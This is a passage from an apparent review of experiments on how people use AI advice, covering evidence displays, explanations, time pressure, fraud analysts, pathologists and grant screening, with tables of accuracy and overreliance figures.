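The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. In the evidence row, the AI was "right" if its verdict, which raters did not see, was right. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
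|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence and search results | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical results give 67.3%, which fits the split between right and wrong.

Evidence was the only display that made people significantly more accurate than unaided raters (p = 0.023). It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. The overall result is not very strong, because the team compared nine displays with the same unaided group. Even if no display had any effect, up to about one in five such experiments would produce at least one difference this clear by chance. Evidence alone was also not significantly better than evidence with reasoning and a verdict.

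The fuller display had much larger effects, raising accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowering it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Adding the confidence score changed little. People were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, and they again did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They followed the AI's wrong answers even though the score was never above 62% on these 280 sentences, which the display labelled "low".

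Jain and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on a verdict when something else accompanies it, such as reasoning or a confidence score, but the evidence that the addition matters is weak. When the AI was wrong, a verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy (p = 0.042) and a verdict alone did not, but the researchers did not compare the two displays directly. One of the displays without a significant effect had almost the same estimated effect as the verdict with a confidence score. The verdict itself may have caused much of the drop in accuracy.

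People were 68.7% accurate with search results alone and 64.9% accurate with the debate, neither significantly different from working unaided. These displays did not help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored them. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the AI had no training in arguing both sides. This may be why the debate did worse than the two-sided explanations for exam questions.

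### When evidence is better than a verdict

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with evidence alone, adding reasoning and a verdict gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore:

19 ÷ (7 + 19) = 0.73, or a little under three quarters

Evidence alone did better on the uncertain sentences because the AI was right on only 60.5% of them. If people behaved the same way on all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, the fuller display would do better. But the AI was more accurate than people on the sentences where it was confident, so accepting its verdict on those would be better still. Separating the confident sentences from the uncertain ones first therefore removed most of the cases where showing a verdict would have helped.

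Evidence may have helped because the AI could find useful information and still draw the wrong conclusion. One example in the paper is whether strawberries provide a significant share of a person's daily vitamin C. According to the quotes, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. A rater who sees only these quotes has to compare the numbers, but one who also sees the verdict "Accurate" can skip that step. If the AI had compared them wrongly, the first rater could still get the answer right. Jain and colleagues did not check how often the evidence was sound when the verdict was wrong, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

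Explanations may also discourage people from reading the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. Of the people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. People read far more here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where most never opened a link. The difference is probably because the documents were already on the page.

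In this case, reading less did not measurably change how people used the verdicts. They used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation and 39.5% of the time with one that argued for the verdict, a difference that chance could easily explain. Since every group had access to the documents, the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence itself helped.

Offering several answers instead of one does not seem to solve the problem. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale and no confidence score. On questions that the AI got wrong, people's majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without the list and 20.6% with it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the list caused the drop, and they used an AI that could not search the web to write the list. They did not test showing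 evidence without a verdict, but recommend it as a promising next step.

Every display in the DeepMind experiment made raters slower than working alone. Search results took longest, and evidence was also among the slower displays, perhaps because people followed the links. A developer with a fixed budget would have to compare the accuracy gained by showing evidence with the accuracy gained by paying for more unaided ratings, since taking a majority vote among raters also improved accuracy.

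### The combined system's 91.3%

The second round had too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help, so the team repeated the evidence condition with 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's confident verdicts was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided raters (p = 0.001) and 87.7% for the AI alone.

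The evidence may not account for all of that 2-point gain. The 89.3% came from the first round, but the new run was open to everyone who had taken part since then, so many of its raters may have had more practice. The third round allowed a fairer comparison because the team ran the unaided and assisted conditions at the same time. The combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence, which suggests that evidence added almost nothing for these raters. Both scores are hard to compare with the 91.3% because they used fewer ratings per sentence.

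### More practised raters

By the third round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their accuracy had risen from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%, slightly above what people shown evidence had achieved in the second round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, now lowered overall accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). In the second round, the gains from seeing the full output when the AI was right had roughly offset the losses when it was wrong.

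Jain and colleagues argue that the value of an interface depends on the skill of its users. This would explain both changes. The evidence display saves raters some searching, which is less useful once they have learned to search well. Wrong verdicts also harm skilled raters more, and right ones help them less, as with the experts in the medical studies. On this view, a developer who tests an interface on beginners should test it again once those users have some experience.

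A side experiment in the second round had similar results. The team offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. These raters were 72.4% accurate with evidence and 68.9% accurate unaided, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.35). More motivated raters may have needed the evidence less. Even with the bonus, raters relied too much on the display with reasoning and a verdict.

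But the amount of practice raters had was not randomly assigned. People who were good at the task, or enjoyed it, may have been more likely to come back, which would raise average accuracy even if no individual improved. Returning raters may also have recognised some of the sentences. Some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and raters in the third round could join more than one condition, so people in the unaided group may have picked up methods from the AI's displays.

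The raters may also have spent longer on each sentence. They averaged 13 ratings an hour across the four conditions of the third round, compared with 25 in the first. Three of those four conditions included AI assistance, which slows people down, so it is unclear how much the unaided raters' pace changed.

The selection of sentences had also changed. In the second round, people rated only sentences on which the AI was at most 75% confident. In the third, they rated sentences from the full set, on which the AI was usually right. Seeing many correct verdicts could have made them more willing to accept a wrong one, which would explain why the full display became harmful without any change in skill.

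The evidence display's estimated benefit was smaller in the third round, but both estimates are imprecise, and a rough comparison suggests the difference could be due to chance. The display may therefore have remained nearly as useful. An experiment that randomly assigned both practice and display could show whether skill changes how much an interface helps.

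## Logic puzzles against the clock: time pressure and the cost of checking

In the fact-checking experiment, raters were slower with every AI display than when working alone. A fact-checker can usually spare the time, but an emergency room doctor may not be able to. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use AI advice with explanations when their time is limited.

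### Medicines for sick aliens

Participants played a doctor treating a series of sick aliens, with five medicines to choose from. Every alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, the alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, migraine and brain fog, and four of its eight rules applied:

1. Brain fog leads to low blood pressure.
2. Brain fog leads to broken bones.
3. Migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquillisers.
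4. Broken bones, thirst and vomiting together call for vitamins.

Both medicines work, but tranquillisers are the better choice because they draw on four of the alien's symptoms, while vitamins draw on only three. Choosing the best medicine earned one point, and choosing a second-best one earned half a point.

The AI recommended tranquillisers and explained that the alien had low blood pressure. That symptom was not on the alien's list, so the explanation supplied the missing step. A participant still had to confirm that brain fog leads to low blood pressure and that the other three symptoms were on the list, but this took less work than going through all eight rules. This check doesn't show that tranquillisers are better than vitamins. If the AI had recommended vitamins because of broken bones, that explanation would also have passed.

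The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average accuracy of 70%. One group of participants worked without the AI. The others saw its advice with explanations in AI-first order, in human-first order, or in a random mix of AI-first, human-first and no advice.

### Why one experiment became two

In the first experiment, 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts. In every other shift, two timers put them under pressure. One counted down the shift, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red as time ran out. Participants could keep working after a timer reached zero.

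In both tables below, the first figure in each cell is without timers and the second is with them. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

| Experiment 1 | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% / 59% | 63 / 41 | – |
| AI-first | 74% / 72% | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
| Human-first | 75% / 75% | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |
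| Mixed | 70% / 65% | 61 / 44 | 59% / 65% |

With AI-first advice, overreliance was only 5 points higher in the timed shifts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But comparing each person's timed and untimed shifts understated the effect of time pressure, because the timers also affected the untimed shifts that followed. People who started with timers hurried throughout, and those who started without them sped up once they had worked a timed shift and kept up that pace after the timers disappeared.

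Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment with 316 new people. Each person worked one 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Experiment 2 | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| AI-first | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Human-first | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixed | 73% / 73% | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

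This time the timers raised overreliance on AI-first advice by 18 points (p = 0.008). Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in speed, accuracy or overreliance. With timers, the AI-first group was faster than the other two and followed bad advice more often, but all three were still about equally accurate.

Accuracy in the AI-first group fell by only 3 points, although overreliance rose by 18 points. The AI gave less than the best advice in about 40% of cases, so the rise in overreliance amounts to roughly 7 more cases in every 100. Some of those involved a second-best medicine, which still earned half a point, and in others the participant might have chosen badly anyway.

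Whether the AI-first order is better under time pressure depends on how serious a mistake would be. At the average speeds in the table, someone with timers would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with AI-first advice and about 22 with human-first advice, at nearly the same accuracy. The faster order is attractive when many patients are waiting and mistakes have mild consequences, but human-first advice may be worth the extra 14 seconds per patient if following a wrong recommendation could kill someone.

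The timers also made the AI more useful. They lowered unaided accuracy by 15 points, so the advantage of AI-first advice over no advice grew from 11 points to 23. Overreliance and the overall benefit of advice can therefore increase together.

The study's main limitation is that every recommendation came with an explanation. The results show how time pressure changes the use of explained advice, but not whether the explanations increased or reduced overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would give similar results, and note that their explanations were unusually easy to verify.

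### When checking is worth the effort

People under time pressure may follow bad advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the AI much easier than doing the task from scratch.

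In a test of this idea, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. A small maze is about as easy to solve as the path is to check, so the explanation saves little work. There was also less overreliance to reduce in the small mazes, which may be part of the reason.

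The format of the explanation mattered too. Some participants saw the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". The list contained enough information to catch every mistake, but people had to trace it through the maze one step at a time, and they followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw no explanation. Fifteen others saw a path that changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of them followed wrong advice. That group was tiny, but the result makes sense because they could see the mistakes without tracing the path themselves.

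Overreliance also fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In a final study, people chose between 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's recommendation and a smaller payment for doing it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, so they seem to have noticed which explanation saved them work.

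This account could explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Judging whether a beer review is positive takes little effort even without an explanation, and a written argument about an LSAT question may take nearly as much work to evaluate as the question itself. But the maze result probably doesn't extend to every explanation. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, while a list of influential words or a heat map can be easy to read without showing whether the answer is right.

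In its simplest form, the cost-benefit account implies that reading an explanation pays only if:

chance the AI is wrong × added chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of the reading time

Take an invented case. A clerk approves invoices with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. Reading the explanation takes half a minute and raises the clerk's chance of catching an error from 40% to 70%. A missed error costs the company $30. The expected benefit of reading is:

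0.2 × 0.3 × $30 = $1.80

On a quiet day, half a minute of the clerk's time costs 50 cents, so the explanation is worth reading. An hour before a payment deadline, each half-minute delays other invoices and costs $3 in late fees, so the clerk does better to skip the explanation, though more errors will get through. Reading saves money on the quiet day if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time, but near the deadline only if it is wrong more than a third of the time.

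The rule counts an explanation only as a way to catch mistakes, so it leaves out the benefit of persuading people to accept correct advice. It also assumes that reading an explanation never makes people worse at catching errors. Kim and colleagues' participants followed wrong answers slightly more often when those answers came with an explanation. If reading an explanation lowers the chance of catching an error, then by this rule it isn't worth any time.

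Reading time also varies widely between kinds of explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and decided again. The second decision took 1.9 times as long with highlighted features as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with them, so they seem to have done most of their checking when it disagreed.

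The same explanations can take some readers longer than others. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations from a language model to charts. In the main sample of 128 people, the median time per page rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second sample of 63 people, it rose by 80% to 158%, depending on the page. The timer also ran while people entered their ratings, so neither result measures reading time alone.

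### Sticking with whatever came first

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people follow the AI more. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues found that people followed it less when given more time. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found the opposite in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*.

In the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with the AI's prediction visible from the start. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the trend only just excludes zero.

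Cao and colleagues had people give a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They separately limited the time to study the case before that answer and the time to reconsider after seeing the suggestion. People with longer to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest a way to reconcile the two results. Moving away from an initial answer takes effort, so people in a hurry stay close to the one they started with, which is the AI's recommendation if they see it first and their own answer if they don't. The alien experiment supports only the AI-first half of this explanation. Timers clearly increased overreliance in the AI-first group, but they did not make the human-first group more resistant to bad advice. Its overreliance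 also rose, from 36% to 44%, though less clearly.

If time is limited, it makes sense to spend more of it where the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with another 479 people. Some had 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the rest. Others had the same time limits and also saw a label showing whether confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same average time, spread evenly in one group and assigned at random in the other.

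Extra time alone did little to improve accuracy. On the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, people with extra time were right 37.5% of the time, compared with about 36% in the two comparison groups. People who also saw the label were right 43.8% of the time (p = 0.003). No group saw the label without the change in timing, so the label alone may explain the whole improvement. Unaided people were right on 61.8% of those cases, so the label recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group with AI, and 61.9% for unaided people.

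### Making people think first

Some designers deliberately make it harder for people to accept advice without thinking. An interface may ask for the user's own answer first, impose a wait, or hide the recommendation until the user clicks for it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. In the cost-benefit account, they add time or effort to accepting the AI's answer without checking it, whereas a good explanation makes the answer easier to check.

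In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of forcing people to think about AI advice. These reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. They also made people less likely to follow correct advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. A busy professional who dislikes the extra step may well look for a way around it.

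The human-first order in the alien experiment is a forcing function. With timers, overreliance was 15 points lower than with AI-first advice, but participants took 14 seconds longer on each alien and were not measurably more accurate.

Making people answer before they see the AI's advice may be worth the time for some people on some cases. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how often they followed bad advice. People who followed it often in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten as well, so an interface could be designed to identify them. On hard puzzles with timers, the half who followed bad advice more often were 55% accurate when they saw the advice first and 70% accurate when they answered first. The other half did about equally well with either order. This analysis was exploratory and used only the group given a mix of advice, so it needs repeating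 with more people before it is used to design a tool.

### Varying the explanation and the deadline together

Testing whether a deadline changes how much an explanation helps at the time of use requires varying both the explanation and the time limit, and very few experiments do this. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), which is more typical, compares limits of 4 and 15 seconds, with and without AI advice, but does not vary the explanation.

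*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) did vary both. It gave 302 people the same kind of hotel reviews that Schemmer and colleagues used. Participants judged each review before seeing the advice, which was right half the time. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw LIME's highlighted words, and a third saw reasons from ChatGPT. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for a right answer, and the second also took away 80 cents for a wrong one. The third paid the 50 cents only if the right answer came within 30 seconds.

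Without the time limit, ChatGPT's reasons improved both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, meaning that people more often switched to correct advice and kept their own correct answers. With the time limit, both ratios fell significantly among people who saw the reasons (p < 0.01 for each), cancelling the gain. These results fit better with people becoming worse at telling good advice from bad than with Haduong and Smith's conclusion that stressed people relied more on the AI. If people had simply relied on it more, they would also have switched to correct advice more often, but they did so less often.

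Participants took about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and 30 seconds without it, so many of them rushed more than they needed to. When they risked losing money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

This is the most direct evidence that a deadline can remove the benefit of an explanation, but it is not strong. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations per payment scheme, and the reported p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. In a separate statistical model, neither pressure nor explanations had a clear effect on switching to correct advice. The original benefit is also hard to explain, because ChatGPT made up reasons for whichever answer the classifier gave. Highlighted words made people switch to correct advice less often, the opposite of what Schemmer and colleagues found with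 a very similar interface.

### Pathologists and trauma doctors

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

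The countdown made the experts rely on the AI slightly more. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the experts' confidence in their estimates was almost identical with and without the countdown.

On balance, the AI helped, reducing the average error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were rushed. Rushed experts with the AI were therefore more accurate, on average, than unhurried experts without it.

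The results are less favourable around 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test needs. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. Experts moved from the wrong side to the correct side, in agreement with the AI, in only 29. Some of these changes would probably have happened without any advice, because the two estimates were made two weeks apart. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so their number is unknown.

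Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. They divide by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' keeping ratio would show a higher rate of harm because it includes only cases where the expert was right at first and the AI's advice was wrong.

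These reversals happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The errors were larger with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe. With so few cases, the gap could easily be due to chance. The study also cannot separate out the effect of explanations, because every AI estimate came with example images and a map of the cells the model had detected.

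Mastrianni and colleagues studied emergency care, where a delay of minutes can be fatal, by asking 35 emergency, surgical and critical-care providers to treat 12 simulated injured children. A recording described each child's condition for about a minute and a half while a countdown ran. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, the screen summarised the findings as they came in. In others, it also gave recommendations at the end, 75% of which were right.

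The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both the summary and the recommendations as without AI (p = 0.01). The summary alone had no significant effect, but it was not significantly worse than the summary with recommendations. Neither display slowed people down. One emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation "forces me to stop and think".

The recommendations may have helped less than this suggests. In cases with recommendations, the answers participants settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in cases with only the summary, although both screens had shown the same kind of information up to then. Part of that gap arises because the early answers exclude mistakes that people corrected after seeing a recommendation. Differences between the cases, or chance, may explain some of the rest.

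In about a third of the decisions, the recommendation appeared after the participant had moved on to the next patient, too late for any explanation to help. Showing the advice earlier would reach more participants, but the AI would have less information about the patient and would probably be wrong more often.

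## Fraud alerts and grant proposals: tests on real work

Fraud analysts at an online retailer spend about a minute on each payment, and a grant competition may receive thousands of applications. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read adds that time to every case. Researchers have tested explanations in both settings using real cases instead of proxy tasks, such as predicting a model's output, and many of the participants already did this kind of work.

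### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

The retailer's software gives each payment a risk score. It approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends most of the rest to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional analysts review 1,300 past payments from this middle band. The researchers already knew which of these were fraudulent.

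The analysts first judged 200 payments from the payment details alone, then another 200 with the risk score as well. For the last 900, they also saw a list of the six factors that had moved the score most, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from decision trees, each produced the lists for 300 payments.

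| Shown to analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

Jesus and colleagues concluded that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored some of the lost accuracy. But the evidence for the loss was weak (p = 0.08), and none of the explanations differed significantly from the score alone.

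The researchers had also selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would see at work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they do in their jobs. The experiment used 500 payments for each display, 3,500 in total. Two new displays showed dummy explanations, made up of either random factors or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

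### Weighing mistakes by money

Accuracy is a poor measure of success when 15% of payments are fraudulent. Someone who approved every payment would stop no fraud but would still be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that a retailer loses through wrong decisions. They set the costs partly by consulting the analysts. Blocking a genuine $100 order costs $80 on average, because the customer may not try another card and may never return. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. A genuine order that goes through is worth four times its price, because the customer is likely to buy again. The formula is then:

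regret = (0.8 × value of genuine orders blocked + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

At these costs, an analyst choosing between approving and blocking an order should block it when the chance of fraud is above about 21%, where the expected losses from approving and blocking are equal. An analyst trying to maximise accuracy would block it only above 50%.

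| Shown to analysts | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random factors | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
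| Details, score and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy but also lost the most money. They blocked fewer genuine orders than those who saw only the score, but they let more fraud through, which is the costlier mistake. They were also the most confident, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. The differences in regret between the score and the explanations were not significant, so LIME may not be worse. But a company that chose a display by accuracy or analysts' confidence would have picked the one with the worst financial result.

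The score saved 28 seconds per payment (p = 0.0001), but explanations added back 6 to 16 seconds. At these speeds, analysts would review about 70 payments an hour with the score alone and 53 with SHAP explanations. The averages seem to include a ten-minute penalty that the researchers added for each payment sent to a senior colleague. Analysts sent 5.9% of payments to a colleague when they worked without the score and 2.2% when they had it, so the penalty would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Most of the slowdown from explanations, roughly 4 to 11 seconds per payment, remains after the penalty is removed.

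Analysts rated the dummy explanations as much poorer information than the real ones, but their decisions were about as good with either. The dummy explanations came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had by then learned to ignore explanations altogether.

### Why the conclusions changed

The 2022 study found that the score saved time without harming decisions, while explanations took time and did not lead to better ones. Explanations did not improve accuracy either, so measuring regret instead of accuracy doesn't account for the change in results. The realistic fraud rate may have mattered more, because analysts who expect little fraud are likely to approve too many payments when half are fraudulent. The analysts in the 2022 study could also now pass on the cases they found hardest.

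Chance may also be part of the reason. The 2021 study's apparent benefit from explanations depended on the drop in accuracy to 51%, measured on only 200 payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues call that benefit statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The studies therefore disagree less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

The 2022 study is the better guide to the analysts' work, but it could have missed a moderate effect. Only about 75 of the payments reviewed with each display (15%) were fraudulent, so the fall in fraud caught from 49% to about 39% could be due to chance. In both studies, the same three people saw the displays in a fixed order, so the effect of the explanation is mixed with that of practice.

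Explanations have done much better in other professional work. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a factory experiment in which people's median error rate was five times lower with explained advice than with unexplained advice. The factory explanations, like the highlighted maze paths, may have been easier to check. An inspector can look for a suspected defect, but an analyst who learns that the delivery address raised the risk score still has to decide whether the address is suspicious.

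### Screening health proposals

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects that address social problems. Staff usually reject about half of the applications in a first screening, and outside judges assess the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice for this first screening on 48 proposals chosen at random from the 531 entries to a 2024 health challenge.

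GPT-4 judged each proposal on five criteria, all of which it had to meet. Three were mainly factual, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two required judgement about whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The researchers set the pass mark so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the proposals, and it passed 20 of the 48.

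In the experiment, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions. Only 72 of them were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students and recent graduates, though Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, calls the screeners experienced evaluators. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without GPT-4's advice, with its recommendations, or with its recommendations and written reasons. Everyone could open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so even screeners working without GPT-4's advice had some help from AI.

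The reasons ran to about 200 words per criterion, or roughly 1,000 words per proposal, and screeners had a timer set to two and a half minutes. Few people could read all the reasons in that time, let alone the proposal. Screeners took about as long in all three conditions, so any time they spent on the reasons left less for the proposal.

| | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
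|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when it said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when it said reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Passed the proposal | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Written reasons raised overall agreement by only two points, but they had a large effect on rejections based on judgement. Of the proposals that GPT-4 had rejected on judgement, screeners rejected 24% without advice, 44% with the recommendation alone and 56% with both the recommendation and reasons (p = 0.006 for the difference between the last two). When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds, reasons made no significant difference. Experts and students responded similarly.

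These effects could be stronger in MIT Solve's normal process, where two screeners assess each application separately and confer only if they disagree. Suppose both see the same advice, and every proposal that GPT-4 marks as failing on judgement has the same chance of rejection. Both screeners would reject such a proposal about 6% of the time without advice, 19% with the recommendation and 31% with reasons. Showing both the same explanation would therefore make the second screener less likely to save a good proposal.

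### From a possible advantage to no benefit

The researchers' view of the written reasons has changed over several versions of the paper. The first version, "The Narrative AI Advantage?" by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), came out in August 2024. In October, Lane presented the work in a UMass seminar (2024) and asked in the title about an "explainable edge" for subjective evaluations.

The main outcome in the early paper was whether screeners passed or failed a proposal, which shows how much the advice influenced them but not whether it improved their decisions. The researchers did see signs of careful checking in the mouse-tracking data. Screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's factual rejections when they also had its reasons. But in a supplementary analysis in the 2025 text, screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better proposals, according to outside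 judges' ratings, than those who had no advice and those who also saw reasons.

Later in 2025, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues gave decision quality more prominence in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They reported that screeners made better decisions with GPT-4's advice than without it, whether or not the advice came with reasons, and that reasons increased agreement with GPT-4 but did not improve decision quality. The working paper's abstract, reprinted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), says that they judged quality by "in-depth expert evaluations".

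According to Wright's account of the latest version, which appeared in 2026, recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no advice, but recommendations with reasons did not. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes the new outcome measure, which used four experts' judgments as a benchmark. The researchers classified each screener's decision as correct, a false positive (passing a proposal the experts would reject) or a false negative (rejecting one the experts would pass). Reasons reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives.

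The team later focused on decision quality, which its registered plan had listed as an outcome along with speed, consistency and confidence. But the team has used more than one measure of quality, which makes a chance finding more likely. In all the versions, written reasons did not improve decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved. It is less certain whether explained advice is better than no advice, because that finding changed between 2025 and 2026.

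The 2026 version argues that persuasive text replaced independent checking, so people corrected fewer of GPT-4's mistakes. That is plausible, but mouse clicks are a crude measure of checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to assess. But participants did not accept significantly more advice, so less checking doesn't always change decisions.

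### Can four experts supply the right answer?

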